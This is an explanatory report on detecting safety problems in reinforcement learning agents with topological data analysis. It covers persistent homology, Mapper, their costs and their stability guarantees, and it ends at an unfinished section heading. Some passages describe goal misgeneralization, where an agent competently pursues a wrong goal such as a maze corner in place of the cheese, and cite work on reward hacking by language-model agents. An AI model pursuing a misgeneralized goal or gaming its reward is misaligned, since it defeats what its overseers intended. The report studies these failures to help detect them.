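# Topological analysis of reinforcement learning agents' internal states as a way to detect hazards and misgeneralized goals

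## What could the shape of an agent's internal states reveal about its safety?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by rewarding good outcomes. Before it acts, the program converts what it perceives into a long list of numbers. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and many points together have a shape. Topological data analysis is a family of methods for measuring the shape of a finite set of points, including how many separate clusters it has, whether it surrounds any holes, and where it branches or narrows. If that shape reflected a danger in the program's surroundings or a flaw in what the program had learned, people might use these methods to find the problem before it showed in the program's behaviour.

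### From observations to a cloud of points

The program that makes the decisions is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, a full description of the situation. The agent usually receives only an observation, such as a camera image or a partial view of a maze, and then picks an action. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. Each action brings a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the reward with the value function, which measures performance in the long run: the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect to collect from there onwards. In symbols,

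V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, to take an example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

Murphy also distinguishes the state of the world from the agent's internal state, which simpler accounts merge. The two can differ a good deal. An agent may see the same image of a door from many places in a building, each requiring a different action, so it has to combine what it sees now with what it saw before.

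In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network processes the agent's observations. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes an encoder that maps a sequence of observations to a vector. A policy network then turns the vector into an action, or a value network turns it into an estimate of future reward. A network's activations are the numbers its layers produce from an input. A state embedding is the vector of hidden-layer activations that the agent's network computes from an observation or a history of observations. Many studies use the last hidden layer, as *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) does. A few thousand state embeddings, together with a way of measuring the distance between any two, form a point cloud.

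In a good representation, according to Echchahed and Castro, points in this cloud lie close together when their states are alike in ways that matter for the task, even if the raw observations look quite different. The cloud is therefore not a map of the environment. A driving agent, for example, can discard the colour of the buildings but should keep the traffic lights.

### Hazards, bottlenecks, collapse and wrong goals

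Four safety-relevant conditions might be detectable in the cloud, and all four have simple versions in a gridworld. A gridworld, as described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), is a grid of cells, like a chessboard, on which the agent occupies one cell and moves to a neighbouring one at each step. In that paper's versions, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for every step, and an episode (one run from start to finish) lasts at most 100 steps.

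A hazard is a state or region of states in which harm occurs or has become unavoidable. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) gives a simple example, a 5×5 grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. In this grid, stepping onto the lava counts as a catastrophe, while running out of time is an acceptable failure.

The words "has become unavoidable" need more care. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, start from a failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, and a margin ℓ(s) that is negative inside that set. They then solve

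V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. This V is a measure of safety and has nothing to do with reward: it gives the worst margin the agent will meet if it behaves as safely as it can from now on. Where V(s) is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does. Their robot arm reaches such a state when it yanks up an open bag of Skittles too fast. Nothing has spilled yet, but slowing down will no longer help. Simple gridworlds have few states of this kind, because an agent beside the lava can usually step away.

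The topological hypothesis is that hazards leave holes in the shape formed by an agent's internal states. If the lava is in the middle of the 5×5 grid, a well-trained agent will visit the cells on every side of it but never the lava itself, so the agent's embeddings might form a ring. The idea has a weakness even at this scale, because a harmless wall in the middle would leave the same ring and lava in a corner would leave none.

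A bottleneck is a small set of states through which nearly all paths between two larger regions must pass. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of how agents can learn reusable skills, gives the example of the Two Rooms task, in which the agent must go through a doorway to reach a goal in the other room. A bottleneck can also be an event, such as picking up the key that unlocks later levels of a video game. Most algorithms for finding bottlenecks treat states as the nodes of a graph, join two nodes when the agent can get from one to the other in a single step, and search for the few nodes or links that connect two dense regions.

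A topological method would look for the same thing in the point cloud, where it would appear as two lobes joined by a narrow neck. The encoder may not preserve the neck, though. If two rooms require the same actions and have similar expected rewards, training may push their embeddings together until the lobes overlap.

Representational collapse occurs when an agent's encoder gives different states nearly the same embedding vector. Suppose a gridworld agent must turn left at one cell to reach the goal and right at another to avoid lava. If the encoder gives both cells the same vector, the policy cannot treat them differently. Moalla and colleagues observed an extreme case in agents that learned Atari games. Most neurons in the last hidden layer became inactive, and the policy then produced the same near-random distribution of actions in every state. One cause of collapse is that the training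 targets keep changing as the agent improves. In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect without an agent by shuffling an image classifier's labels every 20 passes through its data. Neurons went dormant and the features came to occupy fewer dimensions.

When a representation collapses, its cloud of points can shrink in size or in dimension. *Dual-Channel Grounded World Modeling (DCGWM)* (2026) separates complete collapse, in which every input gets the same vector, from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors stay distinct but fill only part of the available space. Even severe dimensional collapse can leave the points easy to tell apart. *JEPA Policy* (2026) reports an ablation on a network that learns by imitation. Removing one training objective squeezed the representation into a subspace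 of about 24 dimensions, yet the network's predictor picked out the correct future representation 97.6% of the time, against 52.5% in the normal run. Measures of the cloud's size, its dimension and what it still distinguishes can therefore all give conflicting results.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study it with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earn almost the same reward. An agent that learned to go to the corner will still go there when the cheese is elsewhere. They call a maze distinguishing if an agent that perfectly pursues the corner can score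 badly on reaching the cheese, and non-distinguishing if every such agent also scores perfectly on reaching the cheese.

Plain incompetence can produce as low a score as a misgeneralized goal, but the agent's behavior looks different. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model playing a gridworld heads for the right goal, passes below a row of lava, miscounts its column and moves up while it is still beneath a lava tile. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, the best known of which uses a game called CoinRun. They formally define the difference from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. One averages over possible reward functions and supposes that the agent is pursuing one of them; the other averages over arbitrary policies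 that pursue nothing in particular. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and the first explanation makes its paths, on average, more probable than the second.

The remedies differ too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works. A better model should reduce incompetence. But if the agent's learned idea of reward is biased, a better model may make matters worse, because the agent will plan more skilfully towards the wrong thing.

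The vaguest of the four hypotheses is that a wrong goal should leave the cloud of embeddings missing some structure or containing some unexpected structure. An agent that seeks the cheese must register where the cheese is, so its embeddings should vary with the cheese's position. An agent that seeks the corner doesn't need that variation, but it may have it anyway, because a network can encode the cheese's position without using it. And if the cheese is in the corner in every maze used to collect the embeddings, neither agent's embeddings can vary with the cheese's position.

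### Three spaces that studies analyse

Papers on "the topology of the state space" do not all analyse the same space, and much confusion follows from running them together.

Some work studies the topology of the environment's states. *TopoExplore* (2026) applies persistent homology, which records the distance scales at which clusters and loops appear and disappear, to an archive of the states an agent has visited. It then uses the loops to decide where the agent should explore next. These loops reflect the environment and where the agent has been, so they don't directly describe the agent's network.

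Other studies analyze the agent's own activations. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) recorded embeddings from an agent that collects coins while dodging spotlights. They estimated the local dimension at each embedding, which is the number of independent directions in which the data spread near that point. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports preliminary results of a similar kind for an agent in Minigrid, a collection of gridworld games. Activations matter most for understanding what an agent has learned, but the choice of layer makes a difference. Curry and colleagues used the first transformer block, whereas Moalla and colleagues used the last hidden layer.

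The remaining possibility is the latent space (the space of internal vectors) of a separate model fitted to recorded trajectories. Nakamura and colleagues compute their safety values in such a space. The robot's task policy can be anything, including a human operator, and their filter doesn't use the policy's internal states. *CHyLL* (2025) applies persistent homology to the latent space of a model of physical systems whose state changes smoothly between sudden jumps, such as a bouncing ball.

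The bouncing ball also shows why a result about one space may not hold in another. The ball's velocity flips at every bounce, so its trajectory jumps in the ordinary state space, but it is continuous in the latent space of *CHyLL*. The model was trained to join these distant points, so anyone who read the latent shape as the shape of the original state space would be wrong. An agent's encoder can make similar changes without being designed to. It may merge two places that look alike, or separate two neighbouring states that call for opposite actions. Holes are certain to survive if the map between the spaces is one-to-one and continuous in both directions. Some looser conditions also suffice, but ordinary training doesn't enforce any of these conditions.

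A separate model can also be wrong, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in a learned world model carry over into the safety judgement built on it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the failure set consists of true states, but the controller receives only observations and the planner works on latent vectors. A claim that a latent region is dangerous therefore still needs to be checked against the true states that the region represents.

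### One state, one trajectory, a population or a checkpoint

Detectors can also differ in what they assess. One might flag a single state in which the agent should stop, a whole trajectory that went wrong, a population of states whose embeddings have a hole, or a training checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) that has degraded. Nakamura and colleagues' safety values each apply to a single state. Curry and colleagues tracked local dimension along single episodes and saw it spike around the moments when the agent collected a coin. Moalla and colleagues tracked the dimension of a whole batch of embeddings throughout training.

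Success with one of these does not imply success with another, partly because false alarms accumulate over an episode. If a detector raises a false alarm on only 1% of safe states and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless episode of 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A detector that classifies individual states well can therefore classify whole trajectories poorly. The reverse can also happen, because safe and unsafe runs may differ clearly on average while their individual states overlap too much for any single state to show which kind of run it came from.

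Topology adds a further difficulty because a hole is a property of a whole set of points. Finding a loop in a cloud of states therefore doesn't identify which state the agent should avoid, or whether its current state is near the edge. Local dimension looks better because it gives each state its own number, though that number depends on which runs are collected. Curry and colleagues calculate it by counting neighbours among some 4,500 observations from 250 runs, and the same state may get a different number with different runs.

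Testing an agent's checkpoints for collapse may not reveal a misgeneralized goal, because an agent with such a goal is by definition competent and its network may pass every test. A single run can't settle which goal an agent has either. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the corner take the same path. A wrong goal is a property of the policy across many situations, including some where the possible goals lead to different behavior.

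A literature search up to December 2026 found no validated topological detector of goal misgeneralization, and no study showing that the shape of the embeddings separates agents with the intended goal from equally capable agents with a wrong one. The closest work it found uses decision trees rather than topology. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that produces decision-tree policies, and tries it on a gridworld where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. A person can see from the tree that the agent has learned a rule that is enough for that layout and has not learned to seek the goal. The case study then tests the agent on layouts with the goal and the lava in different places.

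## How do persistent homology and Mapper measure the shape of data?

By itself, a finite set of points has no holes, and each point is a separate piece. Finding a ring in a point cloud therefore requires a rule for which points belong together, and the two main tools of topological data analysis use different rules. Persistent homology joins points that lie within some distance of each other, and repeats this for every distance. Mapper sorts the points into overlapping groups and draws a graph of the overlaps.

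An agent in a 5×5 gridworld can illustrate both methods. Suppose it has visited the 16 cells along the border and none of the nine inside. Each visited cell is a point (x, y) with coordinates from 0 to 4, so neighbouring cells are 1 apart. These points are positions in the true state space, but the same procedure applies to state embeddings, using distances between activation vectors.

### Joining points at every scale

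Persistent homology starts from a table of the distances between all pairs of points. Pick a scale t and join two points with an edge if they are at most t apart. Wherever three points are all joined to each other, fill in the triangle; wherever four are, fill in the tetrahedron, and so on upwards. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex, or Rips complex for short. Bauer (2019), in *Ripser*, defines it for a finite set X as

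Ripsₜ(X) = {non-empty S ⊆ X : diam S ≤ t},

where diam S is the largest distance between any two points of S. The points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives are called simplices.

No value of t is obviously the right one, so persistent homology uses them all, as Otter, Porter and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology*. Raising t only adds simplices, so each complex contains those at smaller t. This nested sequence is called a filtration.

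Below t = 1, the 16 border cells are isolated points. At t = 1, each cell joins its two neighbours, and the edges form a ring. At t = √2, about 1.41, a diagonal edge cuts across each corner and completes a small triangle, which is filled in. The edges added between then and t = 4 connect only cells on the same side of the grid or on adjacent sides. At t = 4, edges first connect opposite sides, and triangles then cover the gap in the middle.

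### Loops, boundaries and bars

Homology turns the idea of a hole into linear algebra. In the simplest version all arithmetic is modulo 2, so that adding two sets of edges keeps only the edges that belong to exactly one of them. A map d₁ sends each edge to its two endpoints, and a map d₂ sends each triangle to its three edges. A cycle is a set of edges that d₁ sends to zero, which means that the edges meet every point an even number of times. Some cycles only run around filled triangles. These are boundaries, and they don't count as holes. The group H1 is what remains when boundaries are treated as zero:

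H₁ = ker d₁ / im d₂.

Its dimension is the number of independent loops around holes. H0 counts connected pieces in a similar way, and H2 counts hollow cavities.

At t = 1 the example has 16 edges. It takes 15 edges to connect 16 points into one piece, which leaves 16 − 15 = 1 independent cycle. There are no triangles yet to fill in this cycle, so it counts as a loop. At t = √2 there are 20 edges, so there are 20 − 15 = 5 independent cycles, but the four corner triangles fill in four of them, leaving one loop.

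Persistent homology tracks each piece and each loop across scales and records a bar for it. The bar runs from the scale where the feature appears (its birth) to the scale where it disappears (its death), and the bar's length is the feature's persistence. In the example, 16 H0 bars start at 0. Fifteen of them end at 1, when the cells join up, and the last never ends. H1 has a single bar, which runs from 1 to 4. A persistence diagram plots each bar as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other, so long bars appear far from the diagonal.

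Now suppose the agent visits all 25 cells. At t = 1 there are 40 edges. Connecting the cells takes only 24 of them, so there are 16 independent cycles, one for each small square of four neighbouring cells. At t = √2 the diagonals of every square appear and fill it. The long bar is therefore replaced by 16 short bars from 1 to √2. Here the short bars reflect only the spacing of the grid, but Otter and colleagues warn that in some applications the short and medium bars are the features of interest.

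Conventions for t also differ. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) uses the same rule as Bauer, but Otter and colleagues join points up to 2ε apart, so their long bar runs from 0.5 to 2.

Software finds the bars by a kind of Gaussian elimination. It lists the simplices in the order they enter the filtration and builds a matrix with one row and one column for each. The 1s in a column mark the faces of that simplex (the two ends of an edge, the three edges of a triangle). Working from left to right, the software adds earlier columns to later ones, modulo 2, until no two columns have their lowest 1 in the same row. If column j now has its lowest 1 in row i, simplex i created a feature and simplex j destroyed it. In the example, the edge that completes the ring at scale 1 is paired with a triangle that enters at scale 4.

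*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) points out that the finite bars of H0 correspond to the edges of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. H0 can therefore be computed from that tree, and on its own it is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a familiar method. Anything persistent homology adds to older methods comes mainly from H1 and above.

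### Tracing a loop back to states

A bar is only a pair of numbers and doesn't identify the states that produced it, but an analyst can use the elimination to find them. *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) gives the result that, at any scale, certain columns of the processed matrices form a set of cycles that represents all the features present. For H1, each of these cycles is a list of edges, each edge joins two points, and each point is a recorded state. The analyst can list those states and look at what the agent saw in them.

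But the cycle is not unique. At scale 1, the only candidate in the example is the ring through all 16 cells. At √2, a shorter route that skips the four corner cells represents the same loop, because the two routes differ only by filled triangles. From √8 (about 2.83), the middle cells of the four sides are enough. Someone who took the cycle for the edge of a dangerous region would draw that edge through 16, 12 or four cells, depending on the scale and the software.

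The cycle also doesn't list the nine cells that the agent never visited. On a flat grid one can see which cells lie inside the ring, but a loop in a space with hundreds of dimensions has no inside, just as a hoop hanging in a room doesn't divide the room in two. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) faced the practical difficulty of interpreting loops in gene-activity data from single cells. They knew roughly which loops to expect, inspected the cycles by hand, and found several cases in which the most persistent loop was probably the wrong one.

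### Turning bars into numbers

A classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, and two point clouds rarely give the same number of bars. Sets of bars also have no straightforward average. Researchers therefore reduce each set to summary statistics. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, computed 41 numbers for each set of bars from a language model's activations. These included the means, spreads and quartiles of the births, deaths and persistences, the number of bars, and the ratio of birth to death, which doesn't change when the whole cloud is scaled up or down. They discarded numbers that were strongly correlated with others and gave the rest to a logistic regression. The regression classified whole batches of 4,096 activations, not individual prompts.

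Some of these statistics need a definition. Total persistence is the sum of the lengths of the bars. Persistent entropy measures how evenly that sum is spread: if bar i has length ℓᵢ and pᵢ is its share of the total, then

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

*Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) notes that E reaches its maximum, log n, when all n bars are equally long. A persistence landscape turns the bars into functions. Over each bar from b to d, it places a tent whose height at t is min(t − b, d − t). The first function follows the highest tent at each t, the second follows the next highest, and so on. Unlike sets of bars, functions are easy to average and subtract, which is one reason Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024) used landscapes to compare the internal spaces of many models in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*.

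For the two versions of the example the statistics are as follows, with natural logarithms.

| Statistic | 16 border cells | All 25 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Mean death of the finite H0 bars | 1 | 1 |
| Number of H1 bars | 1 | 16 |
| Longest H1 bar | 3 | 0.41 |
| Total persistence of H1 | 3 | 6.63 |
| Persistent entropy of H1 | 0 | 2.77 |
| Total area under the H1 landscape functions | 2.25 | 0.69 |

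The mean H0 death does not distinguish the ring from the full grid. Total persistence does, but it is misleading because the grid without a gap scores more than twice as high as the one with a gap. Entropy is zero whenever there is exactly one bar, however short. The landscape area gives the intuitive ranking because a tent over a bar of length ℓ has area ℓ²/4, so long bars count for much more than short ones. A classifier could learn to use any of the last five rows, but a person choosing one of them to measure "how much hole there is" could easily choose a poor one.

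### Mapper

Mapper produces a graph instead of a list of bars. According to Ballester and colleagues, the user must supply the data, a function called the lens that gives each point one or two numbers, a set of overlapping intervals that covers the range of the lens, and a clustering algorithm. For each interval, Mapper clusters the points whose lens values fall inside it. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes get an edge if their clusters share at least one point.

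The lens determines only which points are grouped for clustering. The clustering can use the full vectors, as it did in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), which applied Mapper to a text model's embeddings. Two points with the same lens value can therefore end up in different nodes, so Mapper can recover loops and branches that a plain projection would lose.

For the 16 border cells, Mapper can use the x-coordinate as the lens, the intervals [0,1], [1,3] and [3,4], and a clustering rule that joins cells 1 apart. The first interval contains seven cells, the left side of the grid plus one more cell at the top and bottom, which form one cluster. The middle interval contains three cells from the bottom row and three from the top row. These form two clusters because the rows are 4 apart. The last interval mirrors the first and gives one cluster. The left and right clusters each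 share one cell with each middle cluster, so the graph is a loop with four nodes and four edges.

With the intervals [0,2] and [2,4], the loop disappears from the graph. Each interval contains nine cells in the shape of a C, which form a single cluster. The two clusters share one cell in the bottom row and one in the top row, but the graph joins overlapping clusters with a single edge regardless of where they overlap, so it has only two nodes and one edge.

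A theorem about nerves explains the difference. The nerve of a collection of sets has a node for each set, an edge for each pair that overlaps, a triangle for each triple with a common part, and so on. A Mapper graph consists of the nodes and edges of a nerve. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) states that a nerve has the same holes as the space its sets cover if every non-empty overlap is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point without tearing. The two C's overlap in two separate pieces, so the condition fails.

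The other settings can also destroy the loop. If the clustering rule joins cells up to 4 apart, the top and bottom rows merge, and the first set of intervals gives three nodes in a line. If the lens is the distance to the nearest edge of the grid, every visited cell has the value 0 and the whole ring becomes one node. Two well-known methods reduce the dependence on these settings. Multiscale Mapper builds the graph for a series of increasingly coarse covers and applies persistent homology to the series. Ball Mapper covers the data with balls of a chosen radius and links the balls that share points, so it needs no lens or clustering algorithm. With radius 1 and balls centred on every second border cell, it gives a loop of eight nodes.

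### What the user has to choose

Most of the caveats on a topological result concern decisions made before any computation. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) took activations from five evenly spaced layers, used only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt, measured Euclidean distance, and computed H0 and H1. Unless they say otherwise, their results come from the second-to-last of the five layers. Researchers studying a reinforcement learning agent must make the same decisions, except that they choose time steps instead of tokens.

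The choice of layer matters even if no layer loses information. Suppose an encoder keeps the x-coordinates of the 16 cells but shrinks the y-coordinates to a quarter of their length. The map is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, so it preserves the underlying ring. But the top and bottom rows are only 1 apart, and edges join them at the same scale at which the ring closes. Four bars, none longer than 0.41, replace the bar of length 3. A short bar in one layer and a long bar in another can therefore describe the same ring. To make such comparisons, Paluzo-Hidalgo tracks features both through the scales within one layer and from layer to layer at a fixed scale.

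The analyst has even more freedom in choosing the distance. If the distance between border cells is the number of steps along the border, the loop in the example lasts from 1 to 6 instead of from 1 to 4. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (Sen, Singh and Tiwari, 2026) uses a flat sheet with a hole in it, rolled up into a spiral, as a test case. Persistent homology with Euclidean (straight-line) distance finds two loops in it, one around the hole and one that comes from the rolling. Damrich and colleagues prefer to link each point to its nearest neighbours and then use effective resistance, which depends on the average number of steps a random walker on those links needs to get from one point to another and back. Points with many routes between them count as close, and one stray link makes little difference.

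The sample affects where a bar starts and ends. If the points along the border were twice as dense, the loop would appear at 0.5 instead of 1, and the mean H0 death would halve, although the ring would be the same size. Clouds with different numbers of points are therefore hard to compare. If the agent visited the centre cell once, the long bar would end at √5, about 2.24, instead of 4. An agent's recorded states come from trajectories, so if it lingers in one room, that room will be overrepresented in the sample. Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 subsamples from each cloud to see how much the bars varied. The subsamples overlapped, so the team did not treat them as independent observations.

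Researchers also choose a scale when they decide which bars to ignore. Sen and colleagues dropped every H1 bar shorter than 0.25 from their reference data. In the gridworld example, that threshold would keep all 16 short bars of the full grid, but a threshold of 0.5 would remove them.

For Mapper, the number of intervals plays a similar role. When Sen and colleagues ran it on the rolled-up sheet, the graph had one loop at resolutions of 8 and 15, but 11 loops at a resolution of 25. Ball Mapper's loop count also varied with its radius. On a noisy circle, it gave 63 loops at a radius of 0.1, one at 0.2, and 16 at 0.35. Many of the extra loops arise because the count uses only the graph's edges, so three balls that all overlap count as a loop even though there is no hole between them.

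*A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (2025) reports that the field has no standard measure of the quality of a Mapper graph. People often adjust the settings by looking at the graphs. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* compared six lenses with the other settings held fixed, which is better than most, but it chose those settings by inspecting the graphs. It is easy to stop adjusting when the graph shows what one hoped to see. If nobody has labelled an agent's dangerous states, there may be nothing to check the graph against.

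### What it costs

The Rips complex grows very quickly with the number of points. In the worst case, N points give 2ᴺ − 1 simplices, so in practice everyone stops at a low dimension. Computing H1 requires the triangles, and N points have up to N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 of them. That is 560 for the 16 border cells, 1.3 billion for 2,000 state embeddings and 11.4 billion for a batch of 4,096. Damrich and colleagues give a worst-case running time on the order of N⁶ for loops and N⁹ for cavities. For loops, twice as many points could therefore take 64 times as long.

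Good software does far better than this on typical data. Bauer's program, Ripser, recomputes columns as needed instead of storing the large matrix, and it identifies many pairs of simplices that appear and disappear at the same scale without processing them in full. On a desktop computer, it found the H1 bars of 2,000 points in 2.4 seconds with 97 megabytes of memory, while a rival program took 95 seconds and 8 gigabytes. It handled 50,000 points on a torus, including cavities, in 117 seconds, but only because Bauer stopped the filtration at a distance of 0.15, which would have excluded any loop that closed at a larger scale. The methods that make Ripser fast also make it harder to see the states behind a bar, because it solves a dual version of the problem and discards the processed columns. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) describes a version for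 graphics processors, which Fay and colleagues used for their batches.

Once the distances are known, the length of the vectors no longer matters to a Rips computation, so embeddings with 4,000 dimensions take no more computation than the same number of points on a grid. This is the main reason studies of neural networks use Rips complexes, and two common alternatives lack this advantage.

Cubical complexes suit images and other data that lie on a grid. They consist of points, edges, squares and cubes, and a square fills in as soon as all four of its corners are present. This gives one loop for the ring of 16 cells and none for the full grid, because there every square fills in at once and the 16 short bars never arise. If each cell is labeled with the time of the agent's first visit, the filtration can follow the order of exploration and record when a loop closed and whether later visits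 filled it. This works well for a map of positions but not for state embeddings, which don't lie on a grid.

Alpha complexes suit points in two or three dimensions. They include a simplex only if the regions closest to its points meet, which keeps the number of simplices small while preserving the holes of the union of balls around the points. But for N points in d dimensions, the worst-case size grows roughly as N to the power d/2, which is too large for raw activations. Wayland and colleagues use alpha complexes after projecting the embeddings down to a few dimensions. How much of the shape is preserved depends on the projection. For example, projecting the ring of 16 border cells onto the x-axis would turn it into a line segment.

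## When can the measured shape be trusted?

An agent's embeddings shift slightly whenever someone retrains the network, adds noise to its observations or records new episodes. The bars of a point cloud are a useful measurement only if such shifts leave them nearly the same. Mathematicians have proved that small movements of the points can't change the bars much. But this guarantee weakens or disappears in several situations common with neural networks.

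### Small movements of the points

Two sets of bars are usually compared by their bottleneck distance, which is unrelated to bottleneck states. A matching pairs bars in one set with bars in the other and can leave bars in either set unpaired. The mismatch of a pair is the difference between the two births or between the two deaths, whichever is larger, and the mismatch of an unpaired bar is half its length. The mismatch of a whole matching is the largest of these values, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest mismatch that any matching achieves.

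Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the original theorem:

d_B(D(f), D(g)) ≤ max |f − g|.

Here f and g are functions on the same space, and D(f) is the set of bars obtained by raising t and looking at the part of the space where f ≤ t. The theorem holds if the space can be built from triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues, and if both functions are continuous and "tame". A function is tame if the homology of that part changes at only finitely many values of t and is always finite-dimensional.

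*Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (2021) sets out a simpler version that is enough for a finite point cloud. The list of simplices is fixed, and the scale at which each one enters changes gradually from its old value to its new one. While the order of entry stays the same, the elimination pairs the same simplices, so the ends of each bar move no further than the entry scales of the simplices that define them. At the moment two simplices swap places, they enter at the same scale, and the bars are the same whichever comes first, so the swap doesn't make the bars jump.

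For example, if each of the 16 border cells of the 5×5 gridworld, which are positions in the true state space, moves by at most 0.1, the distance between any two changes by at most 0.2, and so does the scale at which each simplex enters. The long H1 bar, which originally ran from 1 to 4, now appears by 1.2 and lasts until at least 3.8, so its persistence is at least 2.6. The movement can also create new bars, but none longer than 0.4.

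Analysts often need to compare clouds that don't contain the same points, or even the same number of points. Chazal, Cohen-Steiner and colleagues (2009), in *Gromov-Hausdorff Stable Signatures for Shapes using Persistence*, extended the theorem to this case. Match every point of cloud X with at least one point of cloud Y, and the other way round. The distortion of the matching is the largest difference between the distance separating two points and the distance separating their partners. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance d_GH is half the smallest distortion that any matching achieves, and for Rips complexes

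d_B(bars of X, bars of Y) ≤ 2 d_GH(X, Y).

Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, gave a shorter proof that also covers infinite spaces, provided finitely many points can approximate them to any accuracy. If the distortion is ε, points within t of each other in one cloud correspond to points within t + ε of each other in the other, so every simplex in one complex has a counterpart in the other once the scale grows by ε. Mapping to the other cloud and back increases the scale by 2ε, so any loop that lasts longer than that must appear in both. The constant 2 is the best possible for Rips complexes. According to *Geometric Bounds for Persistence* (2024), it is absent for Čech complexes, which add a simplex when balls of radius t around its points have a common point. This is largely because t is then a radius rather than a distance between points.

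### Samples and stray states

The same theorem covers subsampling. If every omitted state is within ρ of a kept one, the ends of each bar move by at most 2ρ. Suppose the analyst keeps every second border cell. Each omitted cell is 1 away from a kept one, so each end of a bar can move by up to 2, and a bar of length 3 is not guaranteed to survive. This worst-case bound is often pessimistic, and here the loop does survive, with a bar from 2 to 4.

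With more points, the gaps shrink and the bars converge. *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper* (Carrière, Michel and Oudot, 2017) uses the common assumption that a ball of radius t around any point of the space has probability at least atᵇ, where b is roughly the dimension of the data. Under this assumption, the typical error in the bars for n independent points shrinks like (log n / n)^(1/b). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many points if b is 2 and about 1,000 times as many if b is 10.

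Resampling experiments on simple shapes are encouraging. Sen and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 400 points from a noisy circle of 1,000 points and found exactly one H1 bar longer than 0.25 in each. For a rolled-up sheet with a hole, every sample of 1,200 points had two such bars. When they raised the threshold to 0.30, a tenth of the samples had a count outside the accepted range of one or two.

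Resampling is harder to apply to an agent's states, because consecutive states in a trajectory aren't independent. It also can't reveal states that are missing from the whole recording. If the agent never entered a harmless side room, every subsample will have the same gap where the room should be, so the gap will look stable.

A single stray state can change the measured shape more than a small movement of every state. In the earlier example, one visit to the centre cell ends the long bar at √5 instead of 4. This is consistent with the theorem, because the new point is 2 away from its nearest neighbour and, under the bound, the bar's ends can move by up to 4. The bound depends on how far away the furthest outlier is, not on the share of points that are outliers. A million more visits to the border cells would make no difference, because repeated points don't change the shape. This makes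 hazards harder to find, since a recording of an agent that once fell into the lava contains the kind of point that hides the hole.

Carrière and colleagues warn that topological methods can fail completely when there are outliers, and point to distance-to-measure as a remedy, which replaces the distance to the nearest data point with an average distance to several nearby points, so that a lone point counts for little. In a simple version, let m(x) be the mean distance from x to its two nearest neighbours, and replace each distance d(x, y) with d(x, y) + m(x) + m(y). Every border cell has m = 1, so without the stray state the loop lasts from 3 to 6. The stray state at the centre has m = 2, so its edges appear later and the loop lasts from 3 to 5. The loop's persistence therefore falls from 3 to 2, whereas with plain distances it would fall to 1.24.

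The remedy assumes that stray points are isolated. If the agent stays in the centre for three steps, the three identical points are each other's nearest neighbours, so m is 0 there and no loop lasts longer than 0.41. Agents do pause like this, so an analyst would have to average over more neighbours than there are steps in the longest likely pause, or remove repeated states first.

### What an encoder may do to a hole

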